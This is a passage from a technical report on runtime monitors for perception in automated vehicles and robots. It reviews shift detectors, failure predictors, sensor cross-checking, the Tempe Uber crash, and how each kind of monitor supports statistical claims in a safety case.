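An operator who knows that conditions have changed still has to decide whether to clean a lens or retrain the model. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran several shift detectors at once, each on a different part of the system. They tested this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing. A failing camera should change the images but not the aircraft's distance from the centreline, whereas a new airport should change both.

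Each detector plays a guessing game. A network sees an old sample and a recent one and guesses which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time. After n guesses, of which S are correct, the detector's score is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

The score starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and a wrong guess by 0.54. These factors average 1, so the score doesn't rise on average unless the network can tell old samples from new ones. If it can't, the score is a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. The detector therefore raises an alarm at 100, which takes at least 13 guesses.

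The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm, over 100 trials, compared with an older martingale method.

| Shift | Hindy and colleagues | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| New airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |

Neither method raised an alarm when there was no shift. Knowing the type of shift also helped the researchers repair the system. Camera noise raised the mean squared error of the aircraft's position and heading estimates from 0.17 to 0.89. Replacing the camera reduced the error to 0.18, but retraining on all the data reduced it to only 0.55.

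The diagnosis depends on which detector reaches 100 first, because one type of shift can eventually trigger several. When the researchers added a third detector for changes in brightness, it responded first to those changes 89% of the time. The detectors respond to any shift they can recognise, harmful or not. All the simulated shifts made the aircraft's estimates much worse, so the experiment did not test whether harmless shifts would cause unnecessary repairs.

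### What no monitor can see without labels

Suppose a car's camera records the same images equally often on two roads. On both, glare turns some images almost white, and the detector finds nothing in them. A vehicle is hidden in 1% of the white images on the first road and 20% on the second, so the detector is much more dangerous on the second. But a monitor that reads only the images and the detector's output receives the same data on both roads, so it must raise alarms equally often. If it has a 90% chance of detecting the problem on the second road, it also has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm on the first.

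No amount of unlabelled data from the camera removes this limit. Importance weighting avoids it by assuming that the chance of a hidden vehicle in a white image stays the same, which is false here. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption about false alarms doesn't help detect the danger either, because the second model gives identical images identical scores. A lidar might distinguish the roads, since it provides information the camera lacks. A random sample of labelled frames would also distinguish them, and the tests that use labels need no assumption about how the right answers have changed.

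### How long an alarm takes

At 50 km/h, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead is about two seconds away. The table converts the amount of data each method uses into driving time, assuming ten frames a second and treating every frame as a new observation.

| Method | Observations | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues' window | 10 | 1 s | 14 m |
| Martingale, fastest possible alarm | 13 | 1.3 s | 18 m |
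| Labelled test, error rises from 10% to 30% | at least 160 | 16 s, plus labelling | 220 m |
| Yoo and colleagues' mAP estimate | 250 | 25 s | 350 m |
| Amoukou and colleagues' average delay | 427 | 43 s | 590 m |

A real vehicle would need longer than most of these times. The sequential tests assume that observations are independent, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If a detector misses a parked van for three seconds, or thirty frames, that is closer to one error than to thirty. Sampling one frame every five seconds would reduce this dependence, but 427 observations would then take about 36 minutes. In the aircraft simulation, the martingale's network was trained on one image from each taxi run, so its 15 steps can't be treated as 1.5 seconds of video.

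Hindy and colleagues therefore distinguish sudden dangerous events, which need an immediate fallback, from evidence of a shift, which should guide slower decisions, such as whether to retrain the model before the next deployment. An operator could also use this evidence to decide whether to take a vehicle off a route, or to support a safety claim about a fleet. During a drive, an estimate of the detector's error rate over the last few minutes could still help a single-frame monitor. If that rate has doubled, the detector is probably more likely to be wrong on a frame with the same warning signs, so the vehicle should slow down for weaker signs than before.

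## Which perception errors endanger the vehicle?

Critics of novelty detection object that unfamiliar input is only a proxy for wrong output. Failure prediction is open to a similar objection, because wrong output is only a proxy for danger. Suppose a detector misses a parked car 40 metres behind the vehicle. If any missed object makes a frame wrong, this frame counts as an error, even though the parked car won't affect the next few seconds of driving. In another frame, the detector finds a parked car ahead but draws its box half a metre too far from the vehicle's path. If the car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the IoU seen from above is 0.57, which counts as a match at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the planner then leaves 40 centimetres of clearance from the box, the vehicle hits the car. A perfect failure predictor using these criteria would reject the first frame and accept the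 second.

Some designers limit the labels to people or to the lane ahead. This removes many harmless errors but doesn't account for what the vehicle is about to do.

### Following an error through the system

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes distribution shift from functional uncertainty, two ideas that researchers often conflate. Distribution shift describes a population of inputs and helps explain changes in a model's average error. Functional uncertainty is about whether a particular model can handle a particular input.

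Functional uncertainty resembles Guérin and colleagues' model scope, but it lets engineers choose how to measure competence. For a delivery drone, they could measure how well it lands instead of how accurately it detects objects. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone is less likely to crash after missing a distant bird than after missing a nearby tree. They therefore argue that monitors should track how uncertainty passes through the planning software and affects the robot.

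Whether a perception error endangers the vehicle depends on the vehicle's speed and on how long the error lasts. Suppose an obstacle is 20 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 6 m/s² and processes ten frames a second. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the car needs about 2 metres to stop, so the detector can miss the obstacle for about 35 frames before a collision becomes unavoidable. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car needs almost 19 metres, so missing the obstacle for even one frame makes a collision unavoidable.

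A robot can also cause distribution shift through its own behaviour. If engineers collect training data with a slow, cautious drone and then fly it aggressively, other aircraft may react in ways that the training data doesn't include. The drone could avoid some of this shift by flying more gently. Sinha and colleagues propose these as research problems and don't test any solutions.

### Predicting collisions from unfamiliar images

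An earlier method lets unfamiliar input raise an alarm only if it makes the robot less sure of avoiding a collision. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, built it for a small car that drives indoors:

1. A network compresses the camera image into ranges of plausible values for 32 numbers.
2. The system draws several sets of numbers from those ranges, and a second network turns each set into an image. Both networks learned only from familiar images, so the new images tend to look familiar too.
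3. A collision predictor estimates from each image, and from the planned steering, how soon the car will hit something.
4. The car asks a human for help if μ − βσ is below 2 seconds, where μ is the average estimate, σ is the standard deviation and β sets how cautious the car is.

Suppose β = 1 and the car, trained under white ceilings, enters a building with black ones. The reconstructed images may all show white ceilings and the same corridor, with estimates of 3.4, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.6 seconds. Then μ = 3.5 and σ = 0.1, so the car continues. If a strange object appears instead, two reconstructions might show a box and two an empty floor, with estimates of 1, 1, 6 and 6 seconds. Then μ is still 3.5, but σ is 2.5, so the car requests help.

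The researchers trained the system on images from a radio-controlled car in one building and tested it on 29,138 images from another building. The table shows the share of crashes prevented when the car drove itself for a given share of the time. The novelty score measures how unlikely an image is under the model of familiar images, and the ensemble combines several collision predictors.

| Method | 50% autonomous | 70% | 90% |
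|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| One predictor + novelty score | 81.3% | 62.0% | 7.6% |
| One predictor + reconstructed images | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble + reconstructed images | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

Stopping the car at random half the time would avert about half the crashes, so the novelty score did worse than chance. It also detected novelty poorly, since its values for the two buildings overlapped considerably. A better novelty detector would recognise the new building more reliably, but it wouldn't detect when the car was about to hit a wall.

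Most of the benefit came from predicting collisions. Image reconstruction improved the ensemble's performance by less than 2 percentage points at 50% autonomy and slightly reduced it at 90%, which is closer to the level of autonomy people would want in a car. The figures also rest on the assumption that human help always prevents the crash.

The reconstruction step could hide a danger. If the first network ignores a strange obstacle, every reconstruction will show a clear path and the estimates will agree. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that this network may be unreliable on unfamiliar input.

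### Wrong predictions that matter to the planner

In many automated vehicles, the planner relies on a module that predicts where other road users will go. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when a wrong prediction makes the vehicle's situation worse. If the module predicts that a car will stay in its lane, the prediction is equally wrong whether the car turns towards the vehicle or away from it, but only a turn towards the vehicle is a threat.

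Their monitor uses the planner's cost, a number that rises when, for example, the vehicle gets close to another road user. The prediction module generates M possible futures, and the planner calculates a cost for each. When the predicted time arrives, the monitor calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if it is at least as high as all but n of the M predicted costs. The vehicle already computes the predicted costs for planning, so the check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

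Suppose engineers want an alarm whenever the actual cost is in the top 5% of the predicted distribution. Let X be the number of sampled costs that fall in that top 5%. Then

false-alarm rate ≤ P(X ≤ n)

miss rate ≤ P(X > n)

With M = 100 and n = 9, the theorem bounds the miss rate at 2.8% and the false alarm rate at 97.2%. With n = 1, the bounds are 96.3% for misses and 3.7% for false alarms. The two bounds always add up to 100%, so the theorem can give a useful guarantee about misses or about false alarms, but not both. The monitor can still keep both rates low in practice.

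The researchers tested the monitor on 2,568 short stretches of driving from the nuPlan dataset. They labelled dangerous prediction errors by eye from plots of the predicted and actual paths, and found them in 3.5% of the stretches. The planner-based monitor had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the actual path was improbable under the prediction. At its best threshold, the planner-based monitor missed 7.9% of the dangerous errors and had a false-alarm rate of 8.4%. Because the errors were rare, only about 28% of its alarms would have been correct, compared with about 6% for the other monitor.

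The researchers set the monitor to miss at most 5% of anomalies, with a theoretical guarantee, but it missed 13.9% of the errors they had labelled by hand as dangerous. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between definitions, since the best threshold treated roughly the top 35% of costs as anomalous, not the top 5%. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) addresses the same problem using regret, which compares the result of a decision with what the best alternative would have achieved.

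Farid and colleagues' monitor calculates the actual cost from the positions that the perception system reports, a limitation that matters more for perception. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, the pedestrian adds nothing to either the predicted or the actual cost, and the monitor raises no alarm.

### Cross-checking the sensors

Another sensor may detect the pedestrian that the camera missed. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) combine many simple tests in a diagnostic graph. Some nodes represent possible faults, such as an object missing from the camera's list of detections. Others represent tests, and lines connect each test to the faults that could make it fail.

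Most of the tests compare two lists of objects over the area that both sources cover. A test fails if the lists contain different numbers of objects, place the same object at least 2.5 metres apart, or give it different classes. A failed test shows that two sources disagree but not which one is wrong, so an algorithm has to work that out from all the results together.

Suppose the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar about the number of objects, while the lidar and radar agree. In one version of the method, each fault that is present has a probability d of making a test fail, and each absent fault has a probability a of causing a false alarm. The test passes only if none of these happens:

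P(pass) = (1 − d)^(faults present) × (1 − a)^(faults absent)

With d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, the observed results have a probability of 0.905 × 0.905 × 0.9025 = 0.74 if only the camera is wrong, and 0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.9025 = 0.009 if nothing is wrong. The results are therefore about 86 times more likely if only the camera is wrong than if nothing is. This ratio does not account for how common camera faults are.

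The formula can be badly wrong when sensors share a blind spot. If the lidar and radar both miss an object that the camera finds, the formula gives them only a 1% chance of agreeing, but their counts will match and the test will pass. The shared miss would then explain the results at least as well as a camera fault would.

Antonante and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Their ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle and two turkeys in the road. The best algorithm, which was probabilistic, correctly identified whether each possible fault was present 93.3% of the time. A simple rule that attributed the fault to the less reliable of two disagreeing sources was correct 92.4% of the time. Treating every failed test as a fault was 89% accurate at detecting whether anything was wrong, while the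 probabilistic algorithm was 77% accurate because it sometimes classified failed tests as false alarms. The more complex method is therefore mainly useful for finding the source of a fault rather than detecting that one exists.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. When the deer left the radar's field of view, the alarm stopped, because the camera and lidar both missed the deer and so no test failed. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again. Across ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

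The graph identifies the type of fault but not how dangerous it is. The tests exclude objects more than 5 metres from a drivable lane, which removes some irrelevant ones. But they also allow positions to differ by 2 metres, which could place a car in the wrong lane. A count can also match by accident if the camera misses one car and reports another that isn't there. The researchers plan to add a measure of risk, which could use planning costs like those in Farid and colleagues' monitor.

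### Driving without a list of objects

An end-to-end driving system uses one network to convert camera images directly into driving commands, so it has no separate perception output, such as bounding boxes, to check against ground truth. Designers can instead define an error as a driving failure, such as leaving the road.

ThirdEye, by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), monitors a network that outputs only a steering angle. For each image, it calculates how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering. In normal driving, the resulting attention map tends to highlight the edges of the lane. One version of ThirdEye measures how much the map changes from frame to frame and raises an alarm if the change exceeds the normal range.

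ThirdEye learns only from normal driving, so in this report's terms it is a novelty detector, although Stocco and colleagues call it a failure predictor. It uses the network's attention instead of the image. Stocco's team compared it with SelfOracle, which flags images that a network trained on normal driving can't reconstruct well. The 349 failures occurred in a simulator, either when the original network drove in unfamiliar weather or light or when deliberately damaged versions of it drove in familiar sunshine. The table shows averages for alarms one, two and three seconds before the car left the road.

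| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: recall | Precision | SelfOracle: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Weather without the change in light | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Damaged network, familiar conditions | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |

SelfOracle did about as well as ThirdEye when only the weather changed, but it missed a quarter of the failures caused by damaged networks. Its original version, which averages scores over each second instead of taking the highest, missed three quarters of them. A monitor that uses only the image would be expected to miss such failures, because the input was familiar and the fault was in the network.

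ThirdEye's perfect recall on damaged networks is harder to interpret. The researchers set its threshold using the undamaged network, so it may have detected the change in the network rather than signs that the car was about to leave the road. Its recall was also the same at one second and three seconds before a failure, as it would be if the alarm were on most of the time. A better test would measure how often it raised alarms while a damaged network was driving safely.

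More recent robot controllers generate several possible sequences of actions, which a monitor can also check. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the proposed actions are scattered. It measures scatter by entropy, which is low when the actions fall into a few clear groups. Suppose a controller proposes steering angles of −10°, −10°, 10° and 10° to get around an obstacle. These represent two clear choices, and their entropy is 1 bit. Angles of −10°, −3°, 3° and 10° vary less but have a higher entropy, 2 bits, because no two agree.

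Across five tasks, such as stacking blocks and pushing a chair, the combined monitor, which raised an alarm only when both signals did, caught 91% of failures and accepted 65% of successful attempts. When either signal could trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but accepted only 5% of successes. Requiring both signals worked well here because each one caught nearly all failures on its own, so the requirement mostly removed false alarms. On the runway images, it would have missed nearly every error.

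The method's guarantee limits false alarms on familiar, successful attempts, but it doesn't cover the threshold that gave these results. At a threshold it does cover, the monitor accepted 84% of successes and caught 72% of failures. A car on the road has less time to recover than these robots did, and it depends more on what other people do.

### What went wrong in Tempe

The Uber crash mentioned at the start of this report shows how a perception error can combine with other failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its classification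 of her several times.

The crash happened at night on a dry road with street lighting, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known kinds of limitation, including the system's inability to classify such a pedestrian and predict her path. That finding doesn't depend on whether the scene was unlike the training data, so the crash is not clear evidence for novelty detection. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, by contrast, glare, dust or other conditions had impaired the cameras' view.

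The output in Tempe was clearly wrong, but a label that checked only whether the box was in the right place could have marked the frames as correct. Checking the class as well would have marked them as errors. A monitor like Farid and colleagues' might have raised an alarm when the woman moved closer to the vehicle's lane than the system had predicted.

The system's response was also inadequate. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it required more braking than the system was designed to apply. The system was also designed not to use emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that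 the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight were among the contributing factors.

Better perception might still have prevented the crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The vehicle was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. At the braking rate of 6 m/s² that Antonante and colleagues used, it would have needed about 34 metres to stop, so an alarm two seconds before impact would have been early enough if the vehicle had braked immediately. An alarm for the operator would have had to come earlier to give her time to look up and react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash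 or reduce its severity.

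## What safety claim does each kind of monitor support?

Before a company puts an automated vehicle on the road, it has to show that the vehicle is safe enough, usually in a safety case (or assurance case). This document contains a safety claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. To include a perception monitor in a safety case, engineers have to state what they can conclude when the monitor raises no alarm.

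Engineers normally start from a hazard and derive a rule that the machine can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its rule can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by a laser. Perception has no equivalent rule. A laser alone can't distinguish a pedestrian from a car, and a vehicle that stopped for every object would hardly move. A camera image contains the missing information, but nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels.

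The safety case therefore has to rely on statistical claims, and each kind of monitor supports a different one:

- **Novelty detector:** "The vehicle is operating where our validation evidence applies."
- **Failure predictor:** "The monitor catches at least a stated share of perception errors."
- **Performance monitor:** "Average accuracy on this route has not fallen below a set level."

### Operating where the evidence applies

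The validation evidence is mainly an error rate that engineers measured on labelled test frames. If a novelty detector accepts a share A of all frames, and perception is wrong on a share e_A of the accepted ones, then

undetected errors = A × e_A

If 95% of frames raise no alarm (A) and 2% of those frames contain an error (e_A), then 1.9% of all frames contain an error without raising an alarm. The novelty detector is meant to justify using the 2% from validation as the value of e_A on the road, not to reduce the ordinary errors included in the 1.9%.

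Removing outliers doesn't fully justify this, because the remaining frames can still occur in different proportions from the validation frames. In the earlier example of quiet and busy streets, the detector's error rate rose from 3.6% to 8.4% when the car moved to a busier district. Every frame was in-distribution, so even a flawless novelty detector, which flags only frames that were rare in training, would have accepted them all. A safety case that claimed a 3.6% error rate would have understated the actual rate by more than half.

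Engineers can repair the claim by limiting how much the proportions may change. If no kind of accepted frame is more than k times as common on the road as in validation, and the chance of an error on a given frame is the same in both, then

e_A on the road ≤ k × e_A in validation

Busy frames became four times as common in the example, so the bound is 14.4%, above the true 8.4%. But k has to come from records of where and when the vehicles drive, because the novelty detector doesn't supply it. The second condition can also fail, as it did for the two roads with identical glare-filled images but different numbers of hidden vehicles.

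The claim also depends on how much unfamiliar input the monitor lets through. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) sees no reasonable way to justify a figure for that amount. Engineers can collect a representative sample of inputs from inside the intended conditions, but not from everything outside them. They can measure a novelty detector's false-alarm rate and compare it with other detectors on chosen datasets, but they can't say what share of all unfamiliar input it would catch. The paper recommends using advanced novelty detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the numerical argument. It does include simple checks in that argument, such as using GPS to confirm that the vehicle is in the right country, because engineers can estimate how well those work.

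Even a predicted false-alarm rate may depend on an assumption about how the monitored values are distributed. Designers sometimes accept any value within three standard deviations of the average, which covers 99.7% of familiar inputs if the values follow a bell curve. Cheng and colleagues suggest using Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees that at least 89% (1 − 1/3²) of familiar inputs fall within those limits. To guarantee 99.7%, the limits would have to be about 18 standard deviations from the average, and the monitor would then accept far more unfamiliar inputs.

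Cheng and colleagues also describe how to use a novelty detector in a mathematical proof of safety. Engineers take the ranges that a monitor like Outside-the-Box has recorded for one network layer and try to prove that no combination of values within them can make the later layers produce an output listed as unsafe, such as a sharp turn. If they succeed, the guarantee holds for every input that the monitor accepts. Analysing only the later layers also makes the proof much easier than one that covers every possible image.

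However, the proof doesn't cover the earlier layers. If they fail to detect a pedestrian, the values they pass on may all still be within range. Engineers can't list "no pedestrian" as an unsafe output either, because it is the correct output for an empty road.

### Catching a stated share of errors

For a failure predictor, let e be the perception system's error rate and r the monitor's recall. Then

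undetected errors = e × (1 − r)

If perception is wrong on 2% of frames and a failure predictor catches 80% of those errors, 0.4% of frames contain an undetected error. This claim is closer to what a safety case needs than the novelty detector's, and engineers can measure both numbers on labelled frames. It assumes that perception is wrong no more often on the road than in the test, and that the monitor catches at least as large a share of the errors.

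A monitor's recall may not carry over to new conditions because it is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose a test set has 100 missed pedestrians, 80 half hidden and 20 in low sun, and the monitor catches 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Overall recall is 80%. In winter, the proportions might be reversed, and recall would fall to 50% even though the monitor still catches the same share of each kind. If low sun also raised the perception error rate from 2% to 10% of frames, undetected errors would rise from 0.4% to 5% of frames, more than twelve times as many.

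Engineers can instead state a separate recall for each kind of failure. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because it may detect errors better under some threats than others. These tests don't cover failures that the analysis didn't anticipate. The collection of past failures may also overrepresent those that are easy to notice. If a company collects failures from drivers' reports, its test set will contain few of the misses that the drivers also overlooked.

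### How many failures a recall claim takes

Suppose a company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its monitor catches at least 99% of errors. If the true recall were only 99%, the monitor would catch n independent failures in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The company needs a test that a monitor no better than this would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

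The monitor therefore has to catch 299 independent failures without missing any. A test that allows one miss needs 473 failures to support the same claim. The company has to choose the test size in advance, because adding failures until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

| Recall to be claimed, with 95% confidence | Failures needed, none missed | Failures needed, one missed |
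|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If perception is wrong on 2% of frames, finding 299 failures takes about 15,000 labelled frames. A company that wants a separate 99% claim for each of ten threats needs 299 failures for each threat.

Independence is the hardest requirement to meet, because one missed van can fill 30 nearly identical video frames, and a monitor that catches the miss in one frame will probably catch it in the others. A set of 300 frames might contain only ten separate events. If all the frames in an event share the same outcome, catching all 300 supports a claim of only 74% recall at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

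The difference can be large in traffic-sign data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used 39,209 images from German roads, taken from only 1,307 series that each showed one sign as a car approached it. The researchers kept each series together when they divided the data into training, calibration and test sets. They then made 28 altered copies of each test series, with different weather and lens conditions, which produced 329,280 images of only 392 approaches to a sign.

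The same problem affects claims about repeated chances to raise an alarm. A monitor with 60% recall on single frames would catch 99.99% of ten-frame misses if its results were independent from frame to frame, because it would have to fail ten times in a row to miss one. If all ten frames have the same outcome, it catches only 60%. A safety case should therefore count separate events and state how soon after the start of each event the alarm must come.

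### Keeping average accuracy above a set level

A performance monitor compares an estimate of the average error rate with a limit L. The claim holds, at the chosen confidence level, if

estimated error rate + margin for sampling error ≤ L

If the limit is 5% and perception is wrong on 3% of a labelled sample, the margin of error can be at most 2 percentage points. Getting that margin from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence takes about 3,750 independent frames, though sharper methods need fewer. An estimate made without labels also needs a margin for the estimator's own mistakes. Its typical error in past tests isn't enough to set that margin, because the estimator may do worse on the new route.

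The claim is about the average error rate, not individual frames. A detector could be wrong on 1% of frames along most of a route and on every frame in a tunnel that takes up 1% of the driving time. Its average error rate would be just under 2%, well within the limit, even though it would fail throughout the tunnel. The claim can therefore help justify keeping a fleet on the route, but not relying on the detector's output for the current frame.

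The monitor also tracks the error rate without catching individual errors. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 10% and the alarm comes 400 frames later, perception has already been wrong on about 32 more frames than usual. Statistical guarantees for harmful-shift tests generally limit false alarms, not this delay, so the safety case needs separate evidence about the delay.

### Adding the claims together

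Kläs and colleagues show how to combine several of these figures in one calculation, using the example of a system that recognises stop signs in Germany. A violation occurs when the system misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The target is a violation rate of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence.

Let o be the share of use outside the intended conditions and g the share of that use that the vehicle detects. Testing can't cover everything outside the intended conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the system is always wrong there. With e and r as before, but measured inside the intended conditions, their bound is essentially

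violation rate ≤ (1 − o) × e × (1 − r) + o × (1 − g)

The table shows the highest error rate that testing may reveal, after allowing for sampling error, as each consideration is added.

| Added to the argument | Highest permitted error rate |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
| A failure monitor catches at least 30% of errors | 0.21% |
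| A GPS check catches 49.5% of use outside the conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Unfamiliar conditions make up only one input in 2,000 here, but they account for a quarter of the permitted violations. This supports monitoring them, as long as engineers can show how well the monitor works. The safety claim includes the GPS check because it detects 99% of trips abroad, which make up half of the use outside the intended conditions. The other half includes new sign designs. A novelty detector might catch these, but the safety claim doesn't include that benefit.

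The failure monitor helps more. In the example, it caught 85 of about 200 errors, or 43%, but with so few errors, we can claim with 99.99% confidence only that it catches at least 30%. Finding those errors took 100,000 images of stop signs.

Wrong labels cancel much of the benefit. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each wrong label hides a real failure. With testing alone, the system must miss fewer than 149 of the 100,000 signs if the labels are perfect, but fewer than 64 if 0.1% of them are wrong. Checking labels could therefore help this safety case as much as adding a monitor.

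The calculation counts every alarm as a success, so a monitor that rejected everything would bring the violation rate inside the intended conditions to zero. A complete safety case also needs a limit on false alarms and evidence that the fallback is safe. If a monitor catches 80% of errors and the fallback prevents harm in 90% of those cases, together they prevent harm from only 72% of errors.

### Uncertainty wrappers

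Kläs and other researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IESE have built the separation between unfamiliar conditions and likely errors into a type of monitor called an uncertainty wrapper. It surrounds a perception model without reading its internal layers and estimates the probability that the current output is wrong. Groß and colleagues describe its two parts:

- A scope model estimates the probability that the perception model is operating outside its intended conditions. It may check fixed limits, such as GPS position, or measure how similar the input is to the development data.
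- A quality model estimates the probability of an error inside those conditions. It uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about factors such as rain or darkness, to sort inputs into groups with similar error rates.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls such an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level. For example, if a model is wrong on 40 of 500 labelled images taken in heavy rain at dusk, its error rate in that group is 8%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 10%. If the scope model also gives a 5% chance that the vehicle has left its intended area, and the safety case assumes that every output outside that area is wrong, the combined estimate is 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%.

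Keeping the two parts separate lets engineers use different evidence for each. Labelled test images support the 10%, while travel records and expert judgment support the 5%. Experts can also check whether the questions in the tree make sense, which is much harder with a neural network.

The quality model gives every image in a group the same estimate, so it can't identify which images taken in heavy rain at dusk the perception model got wrong. Because the bound describes the group's average, it could be too low if the hardest scenes in that group became more common.

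Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to combine the model's answers over a series of images. Errors within a series aren't independent, because dirt on the sign or the lens affects every image. Multiplying the error probabilities would therefore understate the risk. If the model had a 10% chance of misreading a sign in each of ten images, the result would be a one in ten billion chance that it misreads all ten. Using the highest uncertainty in the series would ignore repeated agreement between the answers. Their quality model instead learns from features of the series, including its length and how often the same answer appeared. They report that combining the answers improved accuracy and that the features improved the uncertainty estimates.

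### When the perception model changes

Companies retrain perception models often, and each update affects the three claims differently. An input-only novelty detector can stay in place if the training data haven't changed, but its claim needs new evidence because the error rate among accepted frames may differ with the new model. A performance monitor that uses true labels can also stay, but engineers have to measure its baseline again. A failure predictor needs the most work, because the new model makes different errors and, if the predictor reads the model's layers, produces different signals.

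Engineers can reuse their labelled frames to find the new model's errors if they haven't trained it on those frames. But a better model makes fewer errors, so proving the same recall takes more frames. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, finding 299 failures takes about 60,000 independent frames instead of 15,000.

It would take much less work to measure a monitor's recall once and multiply it by each new model's error rate than to remeasure recall for every model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this shortcut in a driving simulator. A neural network drove a car, and a separate monitor used lidar to detect imminent collisions and brake. The monitor used no machine learning and did not check for perception errors, but whether the shortcut works is also a question for perception monitors.

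The researchers saved the driving network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed each trip with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This measured the monitor's coverage, the share of the crashes it would have prevented. The table compares two of the versions in the scenarios with extra vehicles.

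| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version drove more safely on its own, but the car with the monitor crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes the monitor could prevent, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the shortcut would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, but the true rate was 0.174.

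A perception monitor could go wrong in the same way. For example, a detector might make 80 easy errors, of which its monitor catches 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it catches 10%. The monitor then catches 74 errors and misses 26. Suppose retraining reduces the easy errors to 10 but increases the hard ones to 30. The detector now makes only 40 errors, but the monitor catches 12 and misses 28. A company that still assumed 74% recall would expect it to miss about 10. If retraining had removed errors without creating new ones, and the monitor had responded to the remaining errors as before, undetected errors could not have increased. Engineers should therefore check each update for new errors as well as for a lower total.

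Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common. Their car was poorly trained and crashed about once every one to three kilometres without the monitor, and the experiment's design prevented the monitor from causing crashes. But the result shows that a safety case can't assume that better perception makes the monitored vehicle safer. The researchers conclude that companies need to test the model and the monitor together after every change to the model.

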